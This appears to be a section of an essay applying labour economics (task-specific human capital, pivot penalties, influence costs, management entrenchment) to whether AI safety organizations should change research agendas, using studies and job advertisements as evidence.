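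In *Enriching a Theory of Wage and Promotion Dynamics Inside Firms*, Gibbons and Waldman (2003) made the idea more precise with the term "task-specific human capital", meaning skill that people acquire by performing particular tasks and that has only limited use in others. They used it to explain why a group of employees who joined a firm at low wages may still earn less than average years later. If many of them started in low-level jobs, they became good at tasks they no longer performed after promotion, so part of their skill went unused.

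A researcher who specializes in one agenda can change employers more easily than she can change agendas. Someone who has spent four years training sparse autoencoders could probably join another interpretability team and be useful within weeks. If her own laboratory switched to studying debate between AI systems, she would no longer use much of what she had practiced, even though her colleagues and salary stayed the same.

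Whether other employers want a researcher's skill affects who loses more when her laboratory switches agendas. If they do, her private loss P is small because she can follow the agenda elsewhere, but the laboratory loses her, and replacing her adds to S. If they don't, she will probably stay and retrain, which keeps S lower, but she has much more reason to argue against the switch.

### Lazear's skill weights

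Skill useful to only one firm seems too minor to explain how much pay depends on staying with an employer. The standard examples are knowing where the restrooms are and whom to ask for help. Lazear's *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2003; journal version 2009) treats all skills as general, but employers differ in the mix they need. Lazear knew of a Silicon Valley start-up whose managers had to understand tax law, economics and Java programming. Many employers want each of these skills, but hardly any other firm wants all three in the same proportions.

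With two skills, a worker's output is

λA + (1 − λ)B,

where A and B are her levels of the two skills and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight her employer puts on A. Let A be skill in interpretability and B general skill in machine learning. A specialist has 10 of A and 4 of B, while a generalist has 7 of each. In a laboratory devoted to interpretability, λ might be 0.8, and the specialist produces 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. In one that mostly needs general machine learning, λ might be 0.3, and she produces 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8.

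| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist (10 and 4) | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| Generalist (7 and 7) | 7 | 7 |

The specialist loses 3 units when she moves from the first laboratory to the second. In general, the loss is the difference between the two weights multiplied by the difference between her two skills, here 0.5 × 6. The generalist loses nothing because his two skills are equal.

The specialist would lose the same 3 units if she stayed and her director adopted an agenda that lowered λ from 0.8 to 0.3. *Task-specific Human Capital and Organizational Inertia* (Delfgaauw and Swank, 2014) reinterprets the model this way, with new technology or competition forcing an employer to redesign jobs. Her response depends on her outside option. If λ is still 0.8 at another laboratory, she can move there and produce 8.8. If λ is 0.3 at every other employer, she will produce 5.8 whether she stays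 or leaves, so her best hope was to prevent the change.

Data on ordinary workers support the model's main idea. Poletaev and Robinson found in *Human capital specificity* that the wage losses of Americans who lost their jobs between 1984 and 2000 depended more on whether their new job used a different mix of skills than on whether it was in another industry or occupation. But Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) concluded in *How general is human capital?* that skills are more portable than economists had thought, partly because people who change occupation tend to choose one with similar tasks.

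### How narrow to become

People also decide which skills to acquire, and in Lazear's model they decide before knowing whether they will stay. Let p be the chance of staying with an employer whose weight on A is λ₁, and let λ̄ be the average weight elsewhere. The worker should keep learning A until the cost of a little more equals

pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ̄.

Suppose, for example, that λ₁ is 0.8, λ̄ is 0.3, and acquiring the two skills costs (A² + B²)/28, so each further unit of a skill costs more than the last. The best choice of A is then 14 times the expression above, and the best choice of B is 14 − A.

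| Chance of staying | Interpretability (A) | General skill (B) | Output if she stays | Output if she moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.2 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 9.8 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |

A researcher who is certain she will stay specializes very narrowly and would lose 4.2 units if she had to move after all. One who expects to leave prepares so well that she gains 1.4 units by moving, and Lazear remarks that losing a job is good luck for such a worker. Researchers also become more specialized the longer they stay, because each round of learning fits their skills more closely to their current employer.

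If p is the chance that the agenda survives, the table implies that the staff of a single-agenda organization who believed in the agenda most firmly will have prepared least for its end. They need not be stubborn or biased, because specializing narrowly was the best choice given what they believed.

The same table gives a reason for some inertia. Staff who are sure that the agenda will last produce 9.5 units each on it, while staff who give it even odds produce 7.4, because they have put more of their effort into skills they might need later. Delfgaauw and Swank show that an employer can therefore gain by promising to keep the current task even if a slightly better one turns up. But once the better task turns up, the employer would prefer to break the promise, and a contract can't easily prevent this because an outsider can't verify which task is more productive.

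Delfgaauw and Swank consider several ways an employer can commit to a task. It can decline to look for alternatives, invest in equipment for the current task, or have a leader who is biased toward it. The leader's bias makes employees work harder only if they share the vision. Employees who don't share it gain because the task is more secure, but lose as much from the risk of being kept on it when it is no longer the best one. A small safety group with a committed founder, recruits who agree with her and software built for one agenda can believably promise to stick with that agenda, even if nobody planned it that way.

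This defence of inertia justifies passing up a small improvement, but probably not keeping an agenda worth 10 when another is worth 16 and switching loses only 4. Delfgaauw and Swank also note that losing flexibility does more harm where conditions change quickly, which describes AI research fairly well. Their argument comes from a two-period theoretical model, so it doesn't estimate how much harder real researchers would work at learning a method if they trusted it to last.

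### How many employers want the same mix

Becker observed that in an isolated company town, all training is specific to the firm, whatever its content, because workers have nowhere else to use it. How specific a skill is therefore depends on market conditions, and Lazear worked out how. He calls a labour market thick when workers can easily find many offers and employers differ little in how much they value each skill.

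Suppose one employer in ten has a λ of 0.8 and the other nine have 0.3. If our specialist loses her job and gets one offer from a randomly drawn employer, she has a 90% chance of losing 3 units, so her average loss is 2.7. With five offers, the chance that none comes from an employer at 0.8 drops to 59%, and her average loss to about 1.8. With twenty offers, the figures are 12% and 0.4. The same unusual mix of skills becomes more portable as offers increase, so in a thick market, where offers are plentiful, people can specialize more and still lose less when they move.

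Lazear also expected people who join a large employer to lose less, because it can offer them a wider range of work. An AI company that closes its interpretability team may have a dozen other teams that could use some of the researchers' skills, whereas a nonprofit with ten staff may have none.

The calculation assumes that employers choose their weights independently. But safety groups read the same papers and often depend on the same few donors, so a result that discredits a method at one group may discredit it at the others too. If the one employer in ten with a λ of 0.8 also moves to 0.3, twenty offers are no better than one. A thick market therefore protects a specialist much better against one director's change of mind than against a change across the whole field. Becker noticed a similar effect in recessions. Employers hesitate to lay off specialists who might not come back, but they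 hesitate less when unemployment is widespread, because the specialists are unlikely to find other jobs in the meantime.

### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) argues that researchers have little choice but to specialize, despite these risks. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, so people must either study longer or learn about less. In a large dataset of inventors, the age at first invention, the degree of specialization and the use of teams all rose over time. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge were more specialized and worked more in teams, but they were hardly older than others at their first invention. This suggests that they coped with the extra knowledge mainly by narrowing their expertise.

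The skill-weights formula leaves out part of this case because it adds the two skills together, so a shortage of one can always be made up with the other. Research problems often require a minimum level of a single skill. If reverse-engineering some part of a model takes an interpretability skill of 9, the specialist can do it and the generalist, at 7, can't, and adding a second generalist doesn't help. A laboratory that employs one person with skills of 10 and 4 and another with 4 and 10 has a researcher at level 10 in each subject. It could also change agenda more easily than a laboratory with two interpretability specialists, though each of its researchers is as narrow as before. In Jones's account, specialization leaves individuals able to do less on their own. A specialist whose team breaks up loses the colleagues who made her skill productive.

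It is hard to tell how much a researcher must learn before contributing to alignment research. According to an advertisement for interpretability scientists, copied on The Rundown AI's job board, "the first textbook is years away". A newcomer has far less to read than in chemistry, so an able physicist might reach the frontier in months. The underlying mathematics and machine learning take much longer to learn, but those are general skills. The argument for narrow training therefore looks weaker for interpretability than for an older science, though it should strengthen as results accumulate.

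### What safety jobs ask for

The employer in that advertisement is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It recruits for several lines of safety work, so its advertisements show how much requirements vary within one employer. In January 2026, it asked interpretability scientists for a strong record of scientific research "in any field" and some work on interpretability. Its advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, online the same month, lists 5 to 10 or more years of building software and some experience of contributing to AI research, but no experience of interpretability.

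The engineers' work is much narrower than the requirements. One of their projects was Garcon, a tool that gives researchers easy access to a model's internal workings. By March 2026, the job centred on specialized infrastructure for extracting a model's internal activity and adding chosen patterns to it to steer the model's behaviour, according to a later version of the advertisement, Workway's *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. In Lazear's terms, Anthropic was hiring people with a great deal of skill B for a job in which they would acquire skill A.

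In March 2026, Anthropic was again advertising for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The role covers seven topics, including supervising models that outperform people, defending models against attack and studying whether models have welfare. Applicants need significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, but only "some familiarity" with safety research. Someone in this job could presumably switch topics without changing employer or job title, which makes a change in λ much less threatening.

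Some research jobs do have narrow requirements. For a research post on reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, Anthropic wants a record of research in reward modelling or a closely related area, and experience of training reward models for large language models. In its advertisement for an engineer to build the software platform for the same kind of work, Anthropic asks only for "prior research experience". For a manager of interpretability research, it looks first for a record of leading technical teams. Engineers and managers can therefore enter with general skills, while researchers need at least some experience of the method.

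The reward-modelling job has the narrowest requirements of these, but it may not be the riskiest to specialize in. Most developers of large language models train them with some kind of reward, so a specialist in reward models has many possible employers, including some with no particular interest in safety. Fewer companies pay people to reverse-engineer neural networks. A skill's portability depends on how many employers want it, and a long list of required methods in a job advertisement is a poor guide to that.

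An older recruiting post by Anthropic suggests that broad recruitment into interpretability isn't new. Most of the team had come from other fields, including physics, neuroscience and data visualization, although applicants still needed some hands-on experience with the subject, such as having replicated a published result. This fits Becker's observation that firms usually teach a new industrial skill first, because they see its value first, and that schools take over some of the teaching as demand grows, as happened with engineering.

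Sometimes the employer pays for training that looks general. For a group of fellows starting in July 2026, Anthropic offered funding and mentorship to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience". In Becker's competitive market, the fellows would have to pay for the training themselves. Lazear would say that trainees won't pay its full cost because few other employers want the resulting mix of skills. Acemoglu and Pischke argue in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* that when labour-market frictions compress wages, a better-trained worker's pay rises by less than her output, and the employer keeps the difference even if her skills are general. Anthropic may also want to try people out before hiring them, or to increase the number of safety researchers, whoever employs them.

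All these advertisements come from one large company, and a small nonprofit may have less time to train people. But ARC and Timaeus, which are much smaller, also ask for broad backgrounds. A more serious problem is that advertisements list only minimum requirements. If hundreds of people apply for an interpretability job, the person hired may have years of experience that the employer didn't ask for.

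Even if employers hire as broadly as they advertise, their staff will specialize on the job. An engineer might arrive with eight years of ordinary software work and spend the next four on interpretability tools. She could probably return to an ordinary software company more easily than a scientist who has worked only on interpretability since university. But if she took the job because she cares about AI safety, that may not feel like much of an outside option.

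## What researchers lose when they change subject: the evidence

The skill-weights example used invented numbers to show a specialist losing output when she moved. Several studies have tried to measure what real researchers lose by changing subject. Most of the evidence comes from old, crowded sciences such as medicine and mathematics, so it may not apply to a field whose agendas are a few years old.

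### The pivot penalty

The broadest study is *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), in which Ryan Hill and colleagues analysed millions of scientific papers and patents. For each paper, they measured how far the author had pivoted by comparing the journals it cites with those the author had cited before. The measure runs from 0, when the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, when none of the journals overlap.

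Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited three journals 60, 80 and 0 times, and her new paper cites them 0, 8 and 6 times. Treating the two lists as vectors, whose lengths are 100 and 10, their cosine similarity is

(60 × 0 + 80 × 8 + 0 × 6) / (100 × 10) = 0.64.

The pivot is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If the new paper cited only the third journal, the pivot would be 1.

Hill and colleagues found that the impact of researchers' new work falls steeply the further they move from their earlier work. This pivot penalty appears in nearly every field of science and in patenting, and it has grown over the past five decades. That growth is what one would expect if the burden of knowledge is increasing, an idea proposed by Benjamin Jones, one of Hill's co-authors. Work from larger pivots is also published less often. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) note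 that Hill's evidence supports the simple explanation that researchers' expertise, reputation and contacts belong to their old community.

Researchers who choose to pivot may differ from those who don't. A researcher whose work is going badly has more reason to try something else, and her next paper might have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers did not choose, such as the COVID-19 pandemic and the retraction of someone else's work they had relied on. The penalty was substantial in these cases too. Among people who wrote about COVID-19, those who had moved further from their earlier work tended to have less impact.

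That makes it hard to blame the whole penalty on weak researchers, but there are other doubts. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, an anonymous evaluator (2025) praised the data in the working-paper version but thought it explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals rather than fields and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the result. For instance, if newcomers' papers take longer to attract citations, an early count would overstate the penalty.

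A pivot penalty also differs from the switching cost S. It compares papers that moved far with papers that did not, but a laboratory deciding whether to leave an agenda needs to know what its next papers would be worth if it stayed. Those papers may be worth much less than its past ones if the agenda is running out of good questions.

### The price of a small move

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) asked how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most medical research through open competitions, where scientists propose their own topics. It also issues calls for research on particular topics, with money set aside for each. Myers compared the text of each call with scientists' earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives more weight to topics that few documents share.

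The data cover about 20 million pairings of scientists and calls. On average, a scientist had about one chance in 1,800 of applying to any given call. Both money and similarity to past work raised that chance, but similarity had three to nine times the effect of money in the checks that put the two on a common scale. The response was also concentrated among scientists who hardly had to change subject. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

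Myers estimated that scientists would need four times the expected funding (the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it) to move to a project one standard deviation less similar to their work. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at an extra $1 million a year and called the move "a qualitatively small difference". In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine on the same animals, while an average one would test a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, still on monkeys. By Myers's estimate, she would need four times the expected funding to prefer the average project.

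This is a surprisingly large sum for such a small change of topic, but it is what scientists demand for moving, which may be much more than their research loses. Some of it covers the real expense of switching, since individual pieces of laboratory equipment often cost over $100,000 and learning takes time. Some of it compensates scientists for giving up work they prefer, which belongs in the private loss P. The topics themselves may also be unappealing. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and scientists may have had good reasons for leaving some of those gaps empty.

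The virologist can also refuse to change topics and propose another monkey trial in the next open competition, so the new topic has to be more attractive than a comfortable alternative. A researcher at a safety nonprofit whose donor has stopped paying for the old agenda doesn't have that alternative, and would presumably switch topics for much less.

Research funded by targeted grants does not seem to have been worse than research funded by open ones. In the analysis with the most controls, winning either kind of grant led scientists to publish in journals whose average impact factor was about 7% higher. Myers concludes that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of directing research. Spending a lot to move scientists to a new subject can therefore be worthwhile, even by a conventional measure of scientific output.

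### Mathematicians who moved

After 1992 more than 1,000 mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, left the former Soviet Union, and around a third of them settled in the United States. Just before the collapse, ten fields, led by differential equations, accounted for 53% of Soviet mathematics papers, compared with 37% of American ones. As a result, some American mathematicians suddenly had many new competitors while others had few. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used this difference in exposure to study who changed subject and how long it took them. Their data include 711,497 papers by 78,684 American mathematicians.

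Americans who had written their first paper in one of the ten Soviet-style fields began to leave those fields. Before the influx, each of their later papers had a 30–35% chance of being in another field, and by 2005 the chance was about 50%. Their chance of writing in another field rose by about 12 percentage points more than that of other American mathematicians. But mathematicians in other countries were moving in the same direction. Borjas and Doran estimate that the larger supply of mathematicians accounts for about 7.5 points of the American change, assuming that new ideas affected every country equally.

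Before the influx, Americans who had started in a Soviet-style field took an average of 2.3 years after their previous paper to produce their first one outside those fields, compared with the usual 0.8 years between two Soviet-style papers. After the influx, the first outside paper took 5.1 years. These averages exaggerate the delay caused by moving, since people who move may be slower anyway or at a slower stage of their careers. Once Borjas and Doran adjusted for individual differences, years of experience and calendar year, a first move added about 0.8 years before the influx and a further 1.3 years after it.

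It may have taken longer because so many people were moving at once and competing for the same new problems. Borjas and Doran also admit that the delay could have caused the move. A mathematician who has proved nothing for three years may look for a new field because she is stuck.

The most prolific 1% of mathematicians in Soviet-style fields were no more likely to leave those fields after the émigrés arrived than before. When they did move, they took less extra time than others. Borjas and Doran infer that those who stayed did so because they benefited from working near talented émigrés. So a researcher's reluctance to move doesn't prove that it would be hard to move, and a laboratory's best interpretability researcher may stay because the agenda suits her.

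Mathematicians with at least ten years' experience, and so probably tenure, were less likely to enter a new field. Yet *Off the beaten path* cites a study that found tenured scientists were more likely to diversify their research. The two findings are compatible, since job security makes it both safer to add a subject and easier to ignore pressure to leave one.

Much of the change came from new researchers, who had no existing subject to abandon. In 1989 about 33% of new American mathematicians wrote their first paper in a Soviet-style field, but by 2007 only about 22% did. A field can change direction considerably through its recruits while many of its older members keep their subjects, but a laboratory of ten people can do so only if it is hiring.

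### Changing subject before the career begins

If expertise and reputation explain most of the pivot penalty, people with little of either should lose less by changing subject. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. They used the text of about ten million abstracts to estimate the distance between the subject of an applicant's previous degree and that of the intended programme. The two subjects differed in 38.5% of the applications.

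Applicants who made an average-sized change of subject were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who made none. The university admitted 15% of applicants, so this is a relative drop of 5.3%, about the same as the drop associated with an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, but under the study's main measure of distance between subjects, this could have been chance.

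Students who had changed subject also took longer to finish. At any given time, a student who had made an average-sized change was 10.7% less likely to be about to graduate than one who had made none (the confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 19%). But Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups published or how often other researchers cited them. Students who changed subject were also no more likely to have outstanding results, which counts against the idea that changing subject sets researchers back a lot on average but occasionally brings great success.

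This result is fairly encouraging for anyone who changes direction early, though it comes from a single university and covers only early publications. The admissions process could also hide a loss. If committees demand more from outsiders, those they admit may be unusually able in ways that grades don't record, and they might have published more than their classmates if they hadn't changed subject.

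Alignment researchers are often more like these students than like an NIH grant-holder with a laboratory full of equipment. But even a career of four or five years is long enough to build a reputation in a small field.

### Whether AI makes entry cheaper

The best-known recent study of AI and scientific careers, Hao and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), examined 41 million papers and found that researchers who use AI tools are not spreading out. Yet an AI system that can explain an unfamiliar literature and write the code for a first experiment ought to make it easier to enter a field. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, users of AI published over three times as many papers and advanced faster in their careers, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. e-mc2.gr's *AI has supercharged scientists—but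 may have shrunk science* adds that AI users' work tended to concentrate on the same crowded problems.

However, Hao and colleagues measured where scientists work, not how hard it would be for them to move. AI could halve the time it takes to learn a new subject and still draw people towards familiar problems, for example because those have more data. Scientists who use AI may also have been more ambitious to begin with. Since the study came out in January 2026, the papers it analyzed all predate the much more capable systems researchers have used since.

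How much AI helps researchers change subject also depends on what makes the move hard. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, borrows a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. AI should help newcomers a great deal if they are slow because they have to read 200 papers and learn a programming library, but it may help much less if nobody in the new field trusts them yet or they can't tell which problems are worth a year of work.

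### From citations to a mission

Citations are a poor measure of what a safety donor is paying for. A paper showing that a popular monitoring method fails might prevent a serious mistake at one AI company but attract only twenty citations, while a convenient new dataset attracts a thousand. Researchers still need citations to get their next jobs, so a lower citation count is better evidence about their private loss P than about the mission's loss S.

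A field can also gain from moves that make individual papers worse. Suppose ten researchers move to a neglected agenda, eight of them produce nothing of interest, and the other two discover a flaw that changes how companies test their models. The average paper gets worse, but the field benefits. Xiang and colleagues mention a real example, the physicists who helped to launch molecular biology. *Off the beaten path* also describes a finding by Azoulay and colleagues (2019) that when a leading life scientist died unexpectedly, outsiders became more likely to enter the field and succeed. The penalty for outsiders may therefore depend partly on who is already there, and a young field has fewer established figures to get past.

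The distances in these studies don't carry over neatly to alignment research either. A researcher who gives up sparse autoencoders to design behavioural tests has changed agenda completely by the field's standards. But papers on both subjects cite many of the same machine-learning venues, so Hill's measure might register only a small pivot. Xiang's data would probably show no change, because both subjects belong to computer science. Myers's text-based measure is fine enough to detect such a move, but he estimated his price from scientists who had expensive laboratories and another source of grants.

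Alignment has a short literature, which should make the field quicker to enter, but other features could make entry harder. When knowledge hasn't reached textbooks, a newcomer may depend on a few busy people who have it. If one result discredits a popular agenda, the researchers working on it may also crowd into the same alternative, as the mathematicians may have done.

### How much better a new agenda must be

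These studies support the premise that researchers' skills lose value when the agenda changes. As with the competency trap, the loss matters less the longer the work will remain useful.

Suppose a researcher produces nothing useful for d years after switching and then works at full speed. If the work matters for T years in all, the new agenda must yield more per year than the old one by a proportion of at least

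d / (T − d).

The table uses the two delays from Borjas and Doran, 0.8 years for an ordinary move and 2.1 years for a move after the influx, and a guess of three months for a move between neighbouring alignment agendas.

| Years the work will matter | Three-month delay | 0.8-year delay | 2.1-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 19% | 72% |
| 3 | 9% | 36% | 233% |

People who expect very capable AI within a few years should therefore be more reluctant to change agenda, other things being equal, because they have less time to make up for what they lose by switching. They also have less time to waste on an agenda that isn't working, which the formula accounts for by comparing yields per year.

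The formula probably overstates the loss, since most people still produce something while they learn. It also leaves out tools, resignations and donors' reactions. When both agendas involve running experiments on language models, the delay from learning new skills seems more likely to be a few months than two years. The Google DeepMind team's report that its skills transferred well supports the shorter estimate. A move from theoretical mathematics to large-scale experiments could easily take a year or more. With three years left, a group facing the three-month delay should switch to an agenda that is 10% better, while one facing the 2.1-year delay should stay even if the alternative is three times as good.

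## Whether staff who depend on an agenda influence the decision to keep it

The fourth premise of the argument against single-agenda organizations is that staff who would lose from a change of agenda influence the decision. Having a motive to oppose the change doesn't establish that they do. A researcher who would lose two productive years has a good reason to object, but her director can overrule her. Staff at Redwood Research, for instance, asked about their job security, which suggests that they were worried but not that anyone kept a project going for their sake. The premise requires some way for private losses to affect what the organization does. Staff might make themselves hard to replace, or influence what the decision-makers believe. A further difficulty in research groups is that the people best qualified to judge an agenda usually work on it.

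### Making oneself hard to replace

Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argued in *Management Entrenchment* that managers spend their firm's money on projects they can run better than any likely replacement. Once they have spent it, firing them is costly, so they can demand higher pay or more freedom. The theory is mainly about chief executives, but it applies to anyone who values a job. A secretary can devise a filing system nobody else can follow, and a plant manager can always be in the middle of a project only he can finish. A research lead whose experiments run on code only she understands is similarly hard to replace, even if she never planned it.

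Their model needs only small changes to fit a laboratory. Suppose a project of size I is worth 8√I − I to the mission if the founder runs it, and 6√I − I if the best available replacement does. The best size under the founder is 16, which is worth 32 − 16 = 16. The founder's advantage over the replacement is 2√I, so it grows with the project. Suppose she can bargain for half of this advantage, in pay or in freedom. If she gives the mission a weight of 0.2 and her bargaining gains a weight of 0.8, she will choose a size of 36. Her advantage rises from 8 to 12, but the project is now worth only 48 − 36 = 12 to the mission. If she weights the two equally, she will choose a size of about 20, and the project will be worth only 0.25 less to the mission than at the best size.

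In the original model, the weight a manager gives to the firm's value is her share of its stock, which is usually small. The founder of a safety nonprofit owns no stock, but she may care a great deal about the mission, which has the same effect as owning a large share. The model therefore suggests that entrenchment does little harm under a sincere founder, at least if she judges her projects correctly.

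Shleifer and Vishny point out that a successor can easily fire the people a manager has hired, so a manager gains less security from specialized hiring than from investments that nobody can reverse, such as a specialized plant, or from people who are loyal to him personally. Steven Spielberg, for example, threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. A founder whose researchers would follow her out has similar protection, and a board that wants a new agenda has to include their departure in the switching cost S.

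The theory can also predict that a leader will abandon an agenda too soon. A manager has a reason to diversify into something that suits him if other people could run the existing business better. A founder who is no longer among the best at interpretability might therefore move to other work prematurely. Evidence against the theory would include leaders who train their successors, document their tools, or move the group to work that a colleague does better than they do. Evidence for it is harder to find. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on managers' strengths are probably good for the firm, and that it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers choose the projects they enjoy.

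### Shaping what the director believes

Staff can also affect a decision without having any power over it. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) use the term "influence costs" for what an organization loses when its members try to sway decisions in their own favour. These costs arise even if the person in charge is honest and intelligent, because she has to rely on others for information, and the employees who have it are often the ones the decision will affect. They may withhold awkward results, polish their credentials instead of doing their current work, or waste time working out what is being discussed and how it might affect them. The argument applies to nonprofits as well as firms.

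A director can't credibly promise to ignore lobbying, because when she has to decide, her staff will have information she needs and she will want to listen. If she understands how they slant their reports, she can sometimes correct for it, but often she can't. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which knows that the military may distort the information it provides but can't separate rivalry between the services and personal ambition from real concern about national security.

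Suppose, as before, that a new agenda is worth 16 but switching to it loses 4, for a net value of 12, while the old agenda is worth 10. Half the staff would report the old agenda's value honestly, and the other half would overstate it by 6. The director can't tell who exaggerates, so she subtracts the average exaggeration, 3, from whatever she hears. If she asks an honest researcher, she hears 10, corrects it to 7 and rightly switches. If she asks one who exaggerates, she hears 16, corrects it to 13 and wrongly keeps the old agenda.

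Now suppose the old agenda is really worth 14, and the staff report this honestly. The director has learned to distrust what her staff tell her, so she corrects the figure to 11 and gives up an agenda she should have kept. Staff influence can in this way make an organization change too readily.

Staff are likely to lobby more to keep an agenda when they would struggle to find other jobs. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that when changing jobs is hard, contracts usually fail to compensate workers for decisions that managers make after hiring them, so workers waste time trying to influence those decisions. An efficient organization limits its managers' discretion, especially over matters that are important to employees but make little difference to the organization, which might include who gets which office. The choice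 of agenda matters a great deal to both staff and the organization, so limiting the director's discretion over it would do the organization much more harm.

This theory predicts the most resistance from staff who would lose a lot if their agenda were dropped and who have poor prospects elsewhere. In 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind more or less argued for giving up its own agenda. But its members expected their skills to transfer and so had little to lose, which means the theory wouldn't have predicted much resistance from them. Stronger evidence against the theory would be a team of specialists with poor prospects elsewhere recommending the closure of their own programme.

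### The people who know most

A director who distrusts her staff could ask outsiders to judge the agenda, but they would know less about it. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied this trade-off at the NIH, where committees of scientists decide which grant applications to fund. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

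To show this, Li needed a measure of a project's quality that didn't depend on whether it was funded. She used the publications and citations that came from the preliminary research in each application, since scientists often publish that work even if the committee rejects them. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) describes an early version of the study, which covered more than 100,000 applications. Each additional permanent committee member who did related work raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3%. Such a member also made the committee over 50% more sensitive to the application's quality.

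Reviewers' knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

However, experts can be harsher on work in their own field. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own expertise, perhaps because people see more faults in work they understand well. They also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which would favour an established agenda even if nobody's job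 depended on it.

The reviewers in these studies were judging other people's projects. A researcher whose salary depends on the agenda she is judging has a much larger stake, so Li's result probably makes insiders look more reliable than they would be about their own work. Staff also know more about the agenda than any reviewer, including its unpublished failed experiments. Evaluators could separate this knowledge from self-interest by asking people who worked on the agenda and left for unrelated reasons, such as a family move, to rate it. If they rate it as highly as current staff do, bias is probably not the main reason for the staff's support.

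### When star scientists die

It is hard to tell whether a subject continues because of its merits or because of the people in charge of it. Economists have used deaths to separate these explanations. Shleifer and Vishny cite evidence that a company's share price can rise sharply when an executive dies suddenly, and suggest that the firm may inherit many of his contracts without having to pay his wage.

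*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) applied the same idea to science. The researchers identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm to find the papers most similar to each scientist's recent work, based on keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, and treated each group of similar papers as a subfield. They then compared 3,076 subfields whose eminent scientist had died with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive.

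After a star scientist's death, the number of papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers a year, they would write about 2 fewer and other people about 8 more. The new papers were also unusually good, as measured by citations. The number of non-collaborators' papers that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited ones showed no clear change.

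Most of the additional authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its main questions but drew on newer ideas and on work from other fields. The star's presence seems to have kept them away.

The stars had not done this by directly controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that review federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders did not want to challenge a leading figure. Consistent with this, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with about 4% for other stars. The increase also tended to be smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions or the subfield was especially close-knit, but the differences were often too uncertain to rely on.

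This is good evidence that prominent people can affect the direction of a subject without making any formal decision about it, but weaker evidence about staff. The star's collaborators, who are the nearest equivalent to a laboratory's employees, published less in the subfield after the star had gone, so most of them don't seem to have been sustaining the old programme by themselves. A subfield is also easier to enter than an organization, because anyone can write a paper. If a laboratory's founder leaves but her former deputies still choose whom to hire, outsiders may never be hired.

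The deaths did not clearly benefit science either. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so their new papers seem to have replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions and suggest that gatekeeping might even help a young field by letting people build on shared assumptions and methods. That is a serious possibility for alignment research, which is still young.

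### Where safety researchers could go

In 2025 and 2026, safety researchers could look for work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at nonprofits such as Redwood, ARC and Timaeus, or at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic alone was advertising for several kinds of safety work. Unlike workers in Becker's company town, safety researchers did not depend on a single employer.

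It is harder to say how many of these employers would have wanted a particular specialist. Measuring how much safety researchers depend on an agenda would require comparing their jobs and salaries before and after it closed, and that direct evidence is missing. None of the studies of entrenchment, influence and peer review described above covers a safety organization.

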